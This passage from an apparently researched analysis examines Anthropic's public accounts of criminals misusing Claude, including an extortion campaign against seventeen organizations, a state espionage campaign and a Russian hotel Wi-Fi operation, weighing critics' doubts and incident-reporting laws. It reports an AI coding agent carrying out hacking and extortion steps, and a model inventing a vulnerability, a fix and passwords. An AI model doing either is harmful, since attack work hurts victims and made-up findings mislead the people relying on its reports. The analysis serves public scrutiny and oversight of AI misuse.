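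| Recipients of indicators | "Key partners" (Anthropic, full report) | "Relevant authorities" (Anthropic, announcement) |
| New classifier | Development begun (Anthropic, full report) | Already developed (Anthropic, announcement) |

The date matters most because, if Anthropic identified the campaign in June, it waited about two months before telling the public. The phrase "the last month" would then make little sense in a report published on 27 August, unless the attacks continued after Anthropic found them, but Anthropic says it banned the accounts at once. Anthropic most likely wrote the passage in early summer and didn't update it. The Hacker News may then have arrived at July by counting back a month from the announcement. But Anthropic's published statements don't rule out that the attacker was also active in July, through accounts the company had not yet found.

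The campaign's pace depends on how long it lasted. Seventeen organizations in one month is fast for one person, but over three months it is between one and two a week, which is less remarkable. At that slower pace, a ban that delayed the attacker by a week would also have spared fewer organizations.

The two reported durations, three months and one month, both seem to come from Anthropic. Klein gave the three-month figure, according to NBC News Clone's *A hacker used AI to automate an 'unprecedented' cybercrime spree, Anthropic says*, an unofficial copy of an NBC News story. OODA Loop's digest of his interview with The Verge puts the attacks on the 17 organizations within one month. Anthropic could easily explain the difference.

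The disagreement about who received the indicators is minor, because Anthropic could have sent them to both groups, and the announcement mentions "third-party safety teams" elsewhere. The two statements about the classifier can't both have been true on the same day, but the full report was probably finished before the announcement. That discrepancy matters only for judging how well protected Claude was at the end of August.

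The report also repeats some of its text. The description of the card shop reappears in the section on synthetic identities, and a sentence about an attacker refining "evasion techniques" with Claude's help appears in two other cases. That sentence fits the malware developer but makes little sense for the forum member who used Claude to sort stolen browsing records. None of this directly involves the extortion case, but it suggests that nobody proofread the report carefully, which is a reason to trust details found only in the report a little less.

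### The case against taking Anthropic's word

Few experts publicly challenged the August report. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, quoted Anthropic's summary at length in *Generative AI as a Cybercrime Assistant* (2025) and added, "This is scary." He raised no doubts about the evidence. One of his readers did raise doubts, commenting that AI vendors are known to oversell how dangerous their agents are.

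Most of the criticism came in November, after Anthropic's report on the espionage campaign. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, called that report odd and added, "Their prior one was, too", presumably meaning the August report. Digitpatrox's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt*, a repost of a BleepingComputer article, quotes his remark. BleepingComputer, a security site, had asked Anthropic for technical details and got no answer.

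The critics' best argument is that Anthropic benefits from the story and also chose which facts to release. A story about a criminal who did a team's work with Claude advertises how capable Claude is and presents Anthropic as the company that catches such people. It can also help Anthropic sell AI for defense, which it urged security teams to try in November. BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks* pointed out that security companies have the same incentive to talk up AI attacks.

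Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went further and accused Anthropic of frightening people "so that open source models are regulated out of existence", as The Stack reported. LeCun had an interest of his own, because Meta released open-weight models that such rules might have restricted. He offered no evidence that Anthropic had invented or exaggerated anything.

Nobody outside Anthropic can check its account of the extortion campaign the way the researcher Sean Heelan checked an earlier claim in 2024. Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, had written that its Opus model could find complex vulnerabilities in source code with trivial prompting. Heelan had the example to examine, and he found that the model seemed to have invented both the flaw and the fix. Clinton replied that he had written for a broad, non-expert audience.

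Anthropic wrote that the criminal used AI "to what we believe is an unprecedented degree". Testing this would require knowing how every other criminal had used AI, including on other companies' models and on private computers. Anthropic can't know that either, since it sees only what people do with Claude. The words "we believe" make the statement honest but not testable. NBC's narrower claim, that this was the first *publicly documented* case of its kind, is better because anyone who finds an earlier published case can refute it.

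Other critics objected that the November report was of little use to defenders. A security specialist who writes as djnn said that a threat report normally contains domain names, file fingerprints, the attackers' tools and advice on finding them in a network. Anthropic had supplied almost none of this. University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that without such indicators, organizations can't tell whether they were victims too. Nor can they tell whether they were victims of the extortion campaign.

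Martin Zugec of the security firm Bitdefender told the BBC that Anthropic had made "bold, speculative claims" without evidence that others could verify. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, praised Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but asked what AI had actually sped up, where it had failed and how often people had stepped in. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes her as wanting prompts, code samples and failures. Anthropic has a fair reason to withhold prompts and working code, since they would help other attackers, but that reason doesn't apply to the number of failures or human interventions.

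In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, the academics consulted mostly believed the events had happened but doubted the degree of autonomy. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many of the details plausible but thought the account as a whole was probably overstated. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen said ordinary scripts could achieve similar efficiencies. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, thought the doubters were missing the point. He considered the attacks themselves trivial and the use of an AI to coordinate them new.

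Klein's answers to CyberScoop partly support the sceptics. He said that people had built the software around Claude, and that this was the hardest part of the operation. He also estimated that the work would have taken a team of about ten without Claude. Anthropic has published no method for either that estimate or the 80 to 90 percent figure.

### What can be said for Anthropic

Disclosure also reflects badly on the company. Anthropic had to admit that a criminal used its coding agent to rob hospitals, and that he got as far as the ransom notes before anyone stopped him. According to the NBC copy, it declined to explain how he had been able to exploit Claude Code so severely. In *Threat report*, the German technology news site heise online remarked on how bluntly AI companies sometimes describe the effects of their own products, and expected the August findings to hurt AI's reputation.

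These admissions are some of the better reasons to believe the account. If Anthropic had invented the story to show off its vigilance, it would probably have said it caught the criminal sooner, and with its automated systems instead of an ad hoc search. It probably wouldn't have volunteered in November that its model made up passwords. But disclosure may have hurt Anthropic's reputation with some audiences and helped it with others, such as business customers. Constellation Research's *Anthropic* (2025) judged that the company was "winning enterprise credibility with the transparency". So the damage to its reputation makes outright invention unlikely, but doesn't remove the motive to exaggerate.

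The victims' need for confidentiality also justifies Anthropic's decision to leave out their names and replace the real ransom notes with simulations. Naming a hospital when a criminal has its patient records could expose it to lawsuits and attract more extortionists. The real notes quoted exact financial figures, which might identify a victim even without a name.

Protecting victims' identities doesn't justify leaving out the attacker's addresses and malware fingerprints, which needn't identify any victim. Klein told CyberScoop in November that Anthropic shared such indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. He said only that the company hadn't wanted to make them public. Publishing indicators can warn an attacker to change servers or disrupt a police investigation, but a ban also warns the attacker, and Anthropic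 had printed the ransomware seller's contact details in August.

### Outside evidence for later cases

Microsoft (2026) supports one of Anthropic's later cases with its own evidence. On 31 July it described a campaign in which a branch of Midnight Blizzard, the Russian espionage group, tampered with hotel Wi-Fi and similar networks. The attackers redirected guests' traffic to their own servers, where they used fake updates to try to install malware or fake sign-in steps to try to capture accounts. Another security company, ReliaQuest, had reported part of this eight days earlier. Microsoft said the group used AI to support "a significant portion" of the operations.

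Anthropic published its account of GTG-20006 in September, citing Microsoft's account. Most of the main elements match: hotel Wi-Fi, redirected traffic, fake updates, and malware for Windows and Android. The malware's name is a small but particularly persuasive match. Anthropic lists a piece of the group's Windows malware as CloudSyncSvc, and Microsoft describes a program that installs itself as "Cloud Sync Service" and receives commands from a control panel called "CloudSync Console".

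Microsoft can ordinarily examine infected computers and attacks on its customers' accounts, while Anthropic can read what the attackers asked Claude to do. When both kinds of evidence point to the same operation, it is very hard to believe that the operation was invented.

The two accounts aren't fully independent, though, since Microsoft thanks both Anthropic and OpenAI for help with its investigation. Microsoft also doesn't name an AI model in its summary, which therefore confirms the attacks and some use of AI, but not how much Claude did. The only sign of AI that Microsoft describes in detail is a malicious script with full explanatory comments and a consistent style, and Microsoft says only that the author "might have" used AI to write it.

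SOCRadar probably has the best outside evidence on Claude Code specifically, because its logs of CyberXero's AI sessions came from the attacker's files, not from Anthropic.

These cases also weaken one objection from November. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop it was strange that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model when they could build their own, and she suspected they wanted to be noticed. But the Russian group apparently also chose a closely watched American model, while working hard to stay hidden. Attackers may accept the risk of being seen in order to use the best model.

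This improves Anthropic's record as a source, which is a reason to give some weight to its account of a case nobody else has documented. But it isn't direct evidence about the extortion campaign, and it doesn't confirm details such as the number of victims or how long the campaign lasted.

### What had improved by September 2026

Anthropic answered part of the criticism in its September 2026 report. It published indicators and described the cases at greater length, with details that others can look up. For example, one suspected ShinyHunters affiliate sold stolen card data through a website whose name imitated the French national police. Anthropic printed the domain, so anyone can check its registration date.

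The company was also more careful about what it knew than it had been in August 2025, when it suggested that its cases "likely reflect consistent patterns of behaviour across all frontier AI models", which it had no way to observe. It later wrote that criminals "claimed" they could control electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, without stating that they could. It also told readers that the cases weren't typical misuse.

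Martin reported in The Record that security experts largely applauded the new report, but he found that it lacked an overall figure for the misuse Anthropic detects. Without one, readers can't tell whether an attacker like the extortionist appears once a year or every week. An increase in case studies could be due to more attackers or just more investigators. The study of 832 banned accounts only partly answers the question of how common such attackers are.

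Publishing indicators does not let outsiders check what Claude did in a given attack, because that would take access to the session records. Anthropic could let an independent reviewer read those records in confidence, much as it commissioned an outside privacy audit of its research tool. The reviewer could then confirm the number of victims and the dates without naming anyone.

### What the law requires

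Anthropic appears to have published the case voluntarily in August 2025. Data breach laws generally require the organization that lost the records to report the breach, and a hospital reporting a theft may not know that the thief used Claude.

California now requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The Assembly passed the law, SB 53, on 12 September 2025, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, according to the California Legislature's analysis. The law took effect in January 2026. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, according to a California State Assembly analysis, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

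A repeat of the extortion campaign would almost certainly not qualify. The law is aimed at catastrophes, which it defines as causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If all 17 organizations had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1 percent of $1 billion. Lawsuits and repairs would add to the damage, but each organization would have to lose nearly $59 million on average for the total to reach $1 billion.

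The statute also requires that a model act with no meaningful human oversight for its cyberattacks, extortion or theft to be covered. By Anthropic's account, humans were "very much in the loop" in this case. Whether a future developer has to report a larger attack could therefore depend on how much the AI did on its own, which is disputed here. The other kinds of incident involve the theft of a model, loss of control over one, or a model deceiving its own developer, and a criminal's use of an ordinary account fits none of them.

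Even a report under SB 53 would leave much unchecked. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the law, a report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. A dated filing would have settled the question of June or July, but the law's list doesn't include victims' names or technical traces. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* also warns that the public may not see companies' reports. Starting on 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report to the legislature on the incidents it has reviewed, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

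New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. It also focuses on catastrophic harm, so it probably would not cover a case of this size. It was set to take effect in January 2027.

The EU's AI Act might apply more broadly. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act's definition of a serious incident has no billion-dollar threshold and includes serious harm to health or property, as well as breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so a lawyer could argue that a mass theft of medical records counts. It is less clear whether the definition covers a criminal's misuse of a model that worked as designed. The duty began to apply on 2 August 2025, after Anthropic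 had identified the campaign, and Anthropic hasn't said whether any victim was in Europe. Any report would go to officials, not to the public.

Public Citizen, a US consumer advocacy group, used the extortion case to argue for binding federal rules. In the group's *AI-Powered Cybercrime Spree Shows Why Regulation Cannot Wait*, J.B. Branch wrote that AI companies face no enforceable federal standards, that criminals now have "a playbook to follow", and that Congress must act before the next wave of attacks. The group objects to letting the industry police itself, and the difficulty of checking Anthropic's account strengthens that objection, because a company that polices itself also decides how much outsiders learn about its failures.

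Public Citizen, however, accepted Anthropic's account without checking it and misreported one detail. It wrote that the breach exposed "classified defense information", but Anthropic had described export-controlled documents, which are often not classified. Public Citizen's statement also doesn't specify which safeguards Congress should require, so it is hard to judge whether they would have stopped this attacker.

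Compulsory reporting is easier to justify, and it has some support inside the industry. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works on security at Google, worried that headlines about Claude's misuse would punish Anthropic for having looked for it. In a post that Martin quotes, he warned that companies will stop sharing such findings unless others encourage or oblige them to continue. A company that never looks for misuse has nothing to report, so a duty to report known incidents wouldn't affect it unless companies also had a duty to look.
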